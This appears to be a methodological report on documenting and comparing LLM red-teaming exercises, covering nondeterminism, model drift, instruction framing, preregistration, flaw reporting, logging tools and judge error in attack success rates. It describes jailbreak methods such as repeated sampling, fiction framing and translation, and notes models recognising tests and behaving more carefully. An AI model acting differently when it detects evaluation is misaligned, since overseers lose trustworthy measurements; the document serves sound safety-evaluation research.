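Random sampling is the most familiar reason that repeated tests give different results. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random choices). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one verdict, for instance a refusal on one run and partial help on another. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with 5.1 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so much of the variation involved a fairly mild harm, and some of it came from the judge.

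A refusal is weak evidence if the tester tried only once. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of an unsafe answer each time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of a set of undisguised requests. The attack success rate, as judged by a model, was 50 per cent.

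Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but usually doesn't, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds 4 again, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

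*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) measured this. The company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test this change raised the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. A red team that controls its own server can accept the slower speed in return for exact repeatability, but a team that uses a commercial API depends on the provider for it.

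Unannounced updates are harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) for more than four months, and tracked the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, which partly explains the high share. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the two providers that answered the researchers' questions declined to give details.

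Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger shift in behaviour under a single alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest". An earlier test, in August 2025, recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, with the same 14 opening prompts, the proportions were roughly reversed. A red team reporting on "GPT-5" could have reached opposite conclusions two months apart.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 per cent in March 2023 to 51 per cent in June. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, the study also measured how often the same version gave different answers to the same question, which was 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. A red team needs a baseline like this before it can attribute a changed result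 to an update.

### Regular reports and change logs

One early response was to ask developers for regular reports. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) took the idea from social media companies, which had published such reports since 2010 but chose what to include. The paper set out six principles, including that outsiders should specify the contents and that every company should use the same format, and listed 100 indicators for developers to report.

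Developers have partly adopted this idea. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), which runs an index that scores developers' transparency, seven companies submitted reports for the December 2025 edition, and the index team prepared six more. But OpenAI's report covered o3, although the company had released GPT-5 four months earlier. Reports that lag behind releases in this way provide useful background, but a red team can't use them to identify the version it tested.

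Abraham and Bucknall would instead tie disclosure to events. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require new tests, and a measurable drift in its behaviour would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would be logged within a fixed period. The log would be the most useful part for checking red-teaming, because a reviewer could compare its dates with those of the exercise.

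### When a model is retired

Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can only audit the old findings, which may not apply to the model's successor. The Partnership on AI says developers should archive old models and document whether people can still use them. A red team can try a newly discovered attack on an archived model to learn how long users were exposed. It can also test a fix by running the same attacks on the versions before and after it.

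Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company kept Opus 3 available as an exception but made no similar promise for later models, because the cost of running old models grows with their number.

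If a company preserves a retired model's weights, the model can be tested later, but outsiders depend on the company to run the test. The weights are only part of the system, so the company would also have to keep the system prompt, filters and serving software. Sometimes another host continues to offer a retired model for a while. Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API, though a test there might involve different filters.

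### Open weights and hosted services

Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep it indefinitely and control every setting. A tester can also record a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* came with code, model weights and the judge's verdict on each prompt, so other researchers can rerun the attacks years from now.

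However, a copy of the weights may not match what people use. A hosting company may run the model at lower precision or add a filter. Other users may remove the safety training, and a red-team result for the original model does not cover their versions. Anyone can still download OLMo, but to repeat the DEF CON exercise they would also need WildGuard and the code that connected the two.

The developer of a closed model controls both the weights and the product, so it could preserve a complete copy of what users had, but outsiders have to trust that it did. Hosted services could offer better evidence than they usually do. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that did the same.

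### Fields that identify a tested system

This list extends ABOUT ML's questions about versions, training data and archiving to cover red-teaming:

- model name and exact snapshot, with a hash if there is one
- dates of the first and last attacks
- whether this was the released version, an earlier checkpoint or a variant without safeguards
- full system prompt
- temperature, other sampling settings and random seed
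- tools and outside data the model could use
- each safeguard, whether it was on, and what it did when it triggered
- route to the model (app, developer's API, another host or downloaded weights), with the numerical precision if known
- dangerous material removed from the training data, and any overlap between that data and the test prompts
- later training, including any use of earlier red-team findings
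- location of the archived system, and who can run it

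## What must be written down about how the exercise was run?

Two red teams can attack the same snapshot of a model, with the same system prompt and filters, and report different findings, for example because one had two weeks and a medical specialist while the other had an afternoon and a list of suggested topics. A record of the exercise has to show such differences. ABOUT ML has only one question about attacks, and it covers none of this, so the items below extend it, drawing mostly on later work on red-teaming.

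### A question bank from 2024

Feffer and Sinha, with three colleagues, made an early attempt to list what a red team should decide and write down. They examined six exercises that had become public, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at an earlier DEF CON. The public could see specific examples of harmful output in only three cases, and all the attacks, 38,961 of them, in only one. Reports usually gave the pay of crowdworkers but not the cost of experts.

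The question bank follows the order of an exercise. Before it starts, the team describes the system and the threat model, explains why it chose this vulnerability, and sets its criteria for success. During the exercise, it records the instructions, the time and computing power available, the testers' access to the model, and any automated tools. Afterwards, it states who will see the findings, why it is withholding any details, and who has to fix the problems.

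A few of these questions are more probing than anything in ABOUT ML. The team has to state in advance how much risk it would accept, which makes it harder for a developer to decide later that whatever the testers found was tolerable. The team also has to consider whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's. However, the question bank has no minimum standard for an answer, and Feffer and Sinha left it to future research to evaluate the questions and improve them with the people who would use them.

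### What goes into the record

For the shop's customer-service assistant, a short (and still invented) record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A stranger with a free account who wants a particular customer's address |
| Definition of harm | The assistant gives the real address of any customer other than the user |
| Testers | Two security testers and a former shop worker, from an outside firm that the developer paid a fixed fee |
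| Instructions | Full text, plus the organisers' answers to testers' questions |
| Limits | Two working days, at most 20 messages per conversation |
| Tools | Chat window only, no automated attacks |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 120 conversations, whatever the result |
| Transcripts | All 120 conversations, plus 9 practice ones that do not count |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | In 2 conversations the assistant called the customer "fictional" |

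The threat model determines what it means when testers find no problems. Feffer and Sinha found that developers more often chose a broad one, such as "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping testers would try many different things. But testers with little time sometimes kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. A team with a broad threat model should therefore also record how many attempts went into each kind of harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that Microsoft's red team describes threat models with a common scheme across its operations, which should make it easier to see what a particular exercise left out.

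The definition of harm tells the judge what to count. The word "real" in this definition would have settled beforehand the four cases in which the assistant made up an address. (How often judges make mistakes, and how to count repeated attempts, matter most when someone compares two success rates.)

Information about the testers helps a reader guess what they could have missed. In the six cases, crowdworkers and event visitors concentrated on harms they could produce quickly, while specialists explored other risks in more detail. The record should also state the testers' relationship with the developer, because an outside firm that hopes for another contract is not fully independent. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, lists possible conflicts of interest as part of the minimum that evaluators should disclose.

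The rule for when testers stop can change the result considerably. Suppose an attack works 5 per cent of the time, and many testers each repeat it until it works once, then report one success divided by their number of attempts. Their figures will average about 16 per cent, because testers who succeed on the first or second try report very high rates. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this. A team that only wants to find out whether the attack can work may reasonably stop at the first success, as long as it says so and doesn't present the result as a rate.

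The team should keep complete transcripts, including failed attempts and the tester's reason for trying each new approach. Readers need the failed attempts to check the success rate and see which defences worked, and a later team can repeat those attempts on a new version. The file should also include practice conversations, labelled as practice. Otherwise, a tester could hide an embarrassing attempt by calling it practice afterwards.

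The last row of the table appears in neither the 2024 question bank nor the newer list of dimensions described below. It is worth including because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a customer. Such a model sometimes remarks on an artificial-looking name or scenario, either in its answer or in the reasoning that some models write out before answering. The team should record how it searched for these remarks, whether it could read the reasoning, and what the success rate would be without the conversations that contain them. Finding no remarks is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, since a model could recognise one without mentioning it.

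### Why instructions are part of the method

The question bank contained only one line about the testers' instructions. In November 2026, several of the same researchers published *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a paper entirely about such instructions. They reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on software, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions.

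Four of these concern the text: how narrow its subject is, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine describe the arrangements around it:

- the expertise that participants need
- the system under attack and the route to it
- rules about what testers may do
- each participant's role, such as prompting or judging
- how the organisers evaluate success
- the required format for results
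- limits on time and other resources
- whether participants work at the same time
- pay and other incentives

The instructions varied widely. One set only told people to make the AI "behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and payment from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's work. Instructions for people often limited what they could do, whereas instructions for software commonly told it to disregard such limits. Some published reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Even the full text of the instructions may leave out guidance that participants received, because organisers of live events answer questions on the spot and seldom write the answers down.

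The researchers then tested how much the instructions matter. They took real instructions from five exercises (by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute) and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm: loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. Each version came in three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest level named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one also requested instructions for making a particular poison.

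This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, generated 100 attacks from each set and used them on five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks in total. The attack software and its settings stayed the same. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the answers, and 20,812 of the attacks gave a usable result.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
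| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects. Attacks from instructions with examples succeeded about 1.5 times as often as attacks from instructions without them. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals. They also suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

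The averages for specificity hide opposite patterns across types of harm. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent for loss of autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent for physical harm. For psychological harm it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, gave harmful answers to 13.9 per cent of the attacks when the instructions named physical harm in general, and to about 5 per cent when the instructions were more specific. A developer could truthfully describe an exercise using either kind of instruction as a test for physical harm.

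The paper concludes that the choice of instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. In its statistical analysis, a typical change of target shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by a factor of 1.24. But adding a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target raised the typical shift between targets to a factor of about 5.7, because that model's defences were so much stronger. The conclusion therefore holds for the five open-weight models, but probably not for a comparison between a weakly defended model and a strongly defended one.

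The main patterns held up fairly well with the frontier model. When it was the target, specificity, examples and definitions still had significant effects in its results alone, but length did not. The researchers also had a frontier model rewrite the instructions and generate new attacks, which they tried on three of the five open-weight models and the frontier target. Success rates rose overall, and specificity and length again had clear effects. The effects of examples and definitions were significant only after the researchers removed an adjustment for differences between the five original texts.

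They removed the adjustment because each original text either had examples or did not, and likewise for definitions, so it absorbed part of the effect they wanted to measure. The same fact is also the main weakness of the findings on examples and definitions. Only two of the five texts contained examples, and those two may have produced better attacks for some other reason. The results on specificity come from a controlled change to the instructions, but the harm sometimes changed along with the level of detail. The narrower versions of "loss of autonomy", for instance, were about copyright.

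The biggest limitation is that no people took part. A language model read the five original texts, which were written for human testers. A person might skip the definitions, ask the organiser a question, or get bored with the examples and try something else. The researchers accept that simulations can't replace studies with human participants. For exercises like the one at DEF CON, the experiment gives good reason to suspect that wording matters, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

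The researchers count instructions as part of the method because the wording helps determine which harms an exercise can find. If testers report few cases of psychological harm, the model may be safe in that respect, or the instructions may have led them to look for other harms. The paper calls a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable", which is a little strong when most of the measured differences are a few percentage points. Still, a team already has the text of its instructions and can keep it with almost no effort. Where publishing the exact words would be dangerous, the researchers recommend describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions.

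### Writing the plan first

The researchers were open about the adjustment they removed, but a reader can't tell from the paper how many other versions of the analysis they tried. Pre-registration can make such choices visible. Before collecting data, researchers put their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository, so readers can later compare the plan with what happened. The practice is well established in medicine and psychology, where it arose partly because researchers were reporting only favourable results.

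*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts preregistration to tests of AI systems. In its six phases, evaluators set their goals, design the test, write and register a project plan, collect the data, analyse it, and write the conclusions. They then file the final report in the registry next to the original plan and explain every departure from it. The plan can stay private or go only to a trusted reviewer, which matters for red-teaming because a public plan could warn the developer or help attackers.

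PREP-Eval allows organisers to depart from their plan. The DEF CON judges, for example, were probably right to change their bounty rules partway through. Under PREP-Eval, the organisers would have logged when and why the rules changed, so readers would know which rules applied to each submission.

Pre-registration fits an ordinary test better than a search for unknown weaknesses. The best attack in a red-teaming exercise is often one that nobody planned, and a tester who stuck to a list of attacks written beforehand would miss it. Carro and colleagues argue that a registered plan allows exploration and only shows which parts were exploratory. But they also write that the protocol is "not well suited" to purely exploratory analyses or to very short timelines, and many exercises are both exploratory and short.

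The two positions are compatible if the team registers the rules of the search but not the specific attacks. It can set the threat model, the definition of harm, the judge's instructions, the time limit and the stopping rule without knowing what the testers will try. It can also promise to report every kind of harm it looked for, including those it didn't find.

An unplanned discovery needs a second, planned test. Suppose one of the shop's testers notices that the assistant tends to leak addresses when the conversation turns to gifts. The team logs the discovery as unplanned. It then writes 50 new conversations about gifts, registers the number and the judge's rules, and runs them all. The result estimates how often this weakness appears. The tester's original conversations can't provide that estimate, because the team chose the topic because those conversations produced leaks, and some of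 the leaks may have been due to chance.

This would also move red-teaming closer to what Carro and colleagues argue it should aim to do, which is to estimate risk from the probability and impact of the problems it finds rather than collect as many problems as possible. Many practitioners would disagree, since a developer who wants to fix a product before release may prefer a long list of problems to a precise estimate for a few of them. A record can serve both purposes if it reports the two kinds of result separately.

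There is little evidence on how well the protocol works for red-teaming. One of its six worked examples is a red-teaming exercise on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, but Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to a study that already existed. They mention that the UK AI Security Institute uses pre-registration and considers it a way to speed up its work. Elsewhere it seems to be rare. In Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, an applicant seeking money for a related tool reports a survey of 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in which none had anything in the field for pre-registration. The applicant benefits from a low figure, but benchmarks are easier to plan in advance than red-teaming exercises, so pre-registration is unlikely to be much more common in red-teaming.

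### Reporting a single flaw

Researchers and ordinary users find many weaknesses by chance, outside any organised exercise, so they have no plan or stopping rule to record. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel present a standard form for these cases, the AI Flaw Report. The form comes from a 2025 paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields.

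The form has fields for the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the developer's policies that it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. Some fields fill in automatically and others are optional, which keeps the form manageable for non-specialists. If the flaw concerns a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding a measure of how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Many DEF CON submissions failed because they didn't include this measure.

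A standard form also helps because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. Longpre and Appel want a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive the reports and pass them to every developer, hosting company or other party that needs to act. They write that many researchers now report a flaw to only one company or to nobody.

Part of the reason is legal risk. A company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and either ban, read broadly, could cover ordinary red-teaming. Longpre and Appel therefore propose a safe harbor, in which the company would commit not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules for testing. The company's disclosure policy would set out those rules and exempt anyone who followed them from liability. Researchers could also report anonymously and stay in contact while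 the company reproduced and fixed the flaw, which a plain email address doesn't allow.

These protections affect the quality of the record, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit has good reason not to write down how many automated queries they sent or from which account. But a safe harbor from one company covers only that company's claims, so a researcher who tests models from five companies would need five such promises, possibly with different rules.

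The form had not become a common standard by 2026, when the FLARE-AI comparison found that reporting forms still differed widely. Even a perfect flaw report can't replace the record of an exercise, because 30 reports about the same model show 30 ways it fails, but not how many attempts it withstood or which harms nobody looked for.

### What testing software logs

Software can do much of the record-keeping for automated exercises. One such tool is garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that runs collections of ready-made attacks against a language model. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces it to teams that want to test a chatbot on hardware they already own.

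As garak's *Reporting* explains, each scan produces a log in which every line is a separate entry with a label for its type. Entries for individual attempts have an identifier and a status: 0 if the software has not yet sent the prompt, 1 if the model has answered but no judge has scored the answer, and 2 once both steps are complete. Separate evaluation entries hold the totals behind each score, including the number of answers that the software couldn't score. The main fields for an attempt, according to garak's *attempt*, are these:

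| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `goal` | Short description of what the attempt was for |
| `probe_classname`, `probe_params` | The test that produced the prompt, and any settings changed from the default |
| `prompt` | What the software sent to the model |
| `outputs` | The model's latest answers |
| `conversations` | The full history of each conversation |
| `detector_results` | The score that each automatic judge gave each answer |
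| `notes` | Anything else, in free form |

A reviewer with this file could count the successes again, read the failed attempts and check whether the automatic judges scored the answers sensibly. The `notes` field could also hold a tester's reason for running a particular test, if the team regularly fills it in.

The software also writes a second file, the hit log, which contains only successful attacks. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* tells users of DefectDojo, a program for tracking security problems, to upload the hit log rather than the full report. That makes sense for people who have to fix the problems, but a reviewer who receives only the hit log can't calculate a success rate. The garak documentation describes a command that converts the full report to the format of the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of flaws, so a team can produce flaw reports without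 retyping the details.

Readers can also misinterpret logs if they don't know the software's conventions. In the Strands Agents testing tool described in *Reading the report*, the field `passed` is always true for an attack that ended in an error. Someone who counted the passes would therefore count crashes as successful defences, making the model look safer than the tests had shown. The documentation warns users to check the `state` field instead, which separates "breached", "defended" and "errored".

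When somebody changes a score in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, the log keeps the original score along with the editor's name and reason, as UK AISI's *Log Files* describes. If the shop's team had used Inspect, a reviewer could see who rescored four of the 18 leaks as non-leaks, and why. For several large providers, Inspect also saves an identifier for each request, which the provider can use to look up what it received. But by default it keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed, so a team that expects an audit should switch on full logging before it starts testing.

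These logs omit the threat model, the testers' expertise and the team's reason for stopping when it did, so somebody has to write these down separately. The team also needs to keep a list of all its runs. Garak saves each scan in its own file, so if a team runs six scans and hands over the best four, the four files don't show that two are missing.

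## When can two attack success rates be compared?

The team that tested the shop's assistant reported an attack success rate of 15 per cent. Suppose a rival shop's red team reports 30 per cent for the rival's assistant. That assistant seems twice as likely to leak addresses, but its testers may have had three tries at each address, or their judge may have counted made-up addresses as leaks. With complete logs from both teams, a reader could find out whether the two rates are comparable, though the logs would not make them so.

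*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and five colleagues at Microsoft, argues that comparisons of attack success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack works better.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an invented medical trial. After three years, 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40 per cent on the standard one. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is assuming that the difference would hold for future patients, and that three-year survival is the right measure of "better", whatever the side effects and the cost. If the researchers had measured survival after two years for one group and three years for the other, doctors would reject the comparison however many patients had taken part.

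A red team's figure has the same limits. It describes the attacks the team ran, while readers want to know about attacks that other people might run. A success rate is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability, and three things define that probability:

- the success criteria, meaning which outputs count as harmful for a given request
- a distribution of harmful goals, meaning what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing
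- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, tools, knowledge and number of tries

A probabilistic threat model is more detailed than usual. The shop's threat model specified a stranger seeking a particular customer's address. A probabilistic version would also include how often that customer is a neighbour, a celebrity or a former partner, because the assistant may protect some of these customers better than others.

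Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, so that a difference between them would support the conclusion being drawn. Measurement validity means that each rate is a good estimate of its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, so rates that don't meet both may still be comparable in some cases. For example, if testers had more tries against one system and still succeeded less often, the unequal number of tries strengthens the case for that system, provided that everything else was equal.

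Using the same procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, one system's developer may have trained it on the test prompts. The procedures also don't have to be identical. A fair test for toxic speech in Canada needs a single definition of toxic speech but different prompts in English and French.

### One try or 392

A published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 failed the test of conceptual coherence. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89 per cent for that attack and 31 per cent for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Generation Exploitation varies only the model's sampling settings, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request.

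The inventors tested their own method by generating 392 answers to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), using a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counting a success if a judge found that answer harmful. They generated only one answer per request for the older method. With a 1 per cent chance per try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98 per cent. The effect of repeated tries is easy to miss in an "attack success rate", because studies of this kind usually report the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

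Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers to each request under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the chance of success on a single try stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, while for others it raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

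Chouldechova and colleagues then used plain repetition as an attack. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but sent the undisguised requests only once, with a 31 per cent success rate on the smallest Llama 2 model. When they sent each undisguised request 50 times at a high temperature, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88 per cent, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is inexact too, but it is a good reason to doubt that elaborate jailbreaks work much better than repeating the request.

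The number of tries can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack that hides the request in layers of fiction and another that keeps rewording it. On the Vicuna model, when the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack only one, rewording had a success rate of 64 per cent and fiction 32 per cent. When each was allowed up to five answers, fiction had a success rate of 66 per cent and rewording 16 per cent. This change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers recommend giving undisguised requests as many tries as the attack gets, so that readers can see what the attack itself contributes.

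An illustration with invented numbers shows why nobody can convert a one-try rate into a ten-try rate without more data. If request *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

success rate within *K* tries = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*K*

Suppose two systems both have an attack success rate of 10 per cent when each request is tried once. In system A, every request has a 10 per cent chance of success on each try. In system B, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest always fail.

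| Tries per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

A team that allowed one try would call the systems equally safe, and a team that allowed ten would call A far worse. The developers would also need to make different repairs, because B has a few gaps to close one by one, while A's refusals are unreliable everywhere.

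To correct the figure, a reader needs to know the result of every try for every request, the maximum number of tries, and whether testers stopped at the first success. The team must also have tried each request more than once, because with a single try the two systems produce the same results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a way to predict the success rate for many tries from the results of fewer, by estimating how the chance of success varies between requests. The simple formula above doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal, because those tries are not independent.

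### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Two teams that allow the same number of tries may still measure badly, for instance because their test requests are not harmful. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests, each meant to violate an AI company's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read them and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "Political Activities", only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80 per cent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses.

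One kind of harm can also have a higher attack success rate than another just because the requests used to test it were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another.

The other main source of error is the judge. The simplest automatic judge looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts any answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate under this rule, 96.0 per cent, but the lowest, 2.7 per cent, when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

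Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on 730 answers that people had labelled. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged failed attacks as successful 5.8 per cent of the time in one set of answers and 3.9 per cent in the other.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the language model that applies its instructions. In *JailMeter* (2026), the StrongREJECT judge detected only 26 per cent of the successful attacks in a set of answers from GPT-4o mini. Mu ran StrongREJECT on the same set with a different language model, and it came second of six, with 93 per cent accuracy. A report that names only "StrongREJECT" therefore omits the language model, which the reader also needs to know.

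*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four automatic judges did little better than guessing on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, correctly classified 45 per cent of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to undisguised requests. Mu had found the same classifier right 88 per cent of the time on another set.

The difference comes at least partly from how the researchers chose the answers. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. They considered 1,437 of these 6,642 answers (22 per cent) harmful. The study is therefore a harder test for judges than ordinary use, and it can't show how many successes the first judge missed. But success rates are made up of flagged answers, so the result is still worrying. In one comparison, an attack that tries thousands of variations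 of a request fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because nearly all of them sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

A second illustration, also invented, shows how much damage a fairly good judge can do:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

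Suppose 2 per cent of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed. The judge flags 18 of them along with 49 failures, so the team reports a success rate of 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1 per cent, the reported rate falls only to 5.9 per cent.

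False alarms add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even if every attack failed, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would report success for 39.5 per cent of requests when each request is tried 50 times.

A reader who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains:

true rate = (reported rate − share of failures wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of successes caught − share of failures wrongly flagged)

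In the illustration, this is 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2 per cent. When successes are rare, a small error in the judge's false-alarm rate can change the corrected rate a lot. If the judge flagged 6 per cent of failed attacks as successes rather than 5, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 0.8 per cent. To measure a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 failed attacks.

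The record should therefore include the judge's exact model, instructions and threshold for success, along with any answers it couldn't score. It should also include a sample of answers that people have labelled, with the judge's verdict on each. The sample must include answers the judge did not count as successes, or readers can't estimate how many successes the judge missed.

To compare attack success rates, the team needs these error rates separately for each system and each attack. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. The measured success rates are still 60 per cent for the first system and 46 per cent for the second, because the judge correctly flags 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of failures on the first, compared with 76 and 16 per cent on the second.

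They also cite a jailbreak study in which judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, the success rate was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's errors once and applying them to every model can reverse a comparison. Evaluators may be tempted to do this because human labels are expensive. In a test based on exam questions, a correction with shared error rates confidently favoured the less accurate model. The judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, not harmful or harmless, but the arithmetic is the same.

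### Chance, and what a clean result shows

Even with matched conditions and a perfect judge, measured success rates vary by chance. Suppose a team runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The team can therefore give about 1 per cent as a 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate.

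When no patient in a study has a given side effect, medical researchers can estimate the upper bound on its rate with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs this rule with the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a red team, thoroughness depends partly on how many successful attacks the judge misses. If it misses a tenth of them, an upper bound of 1 per cent rises to 1.1 per cent.

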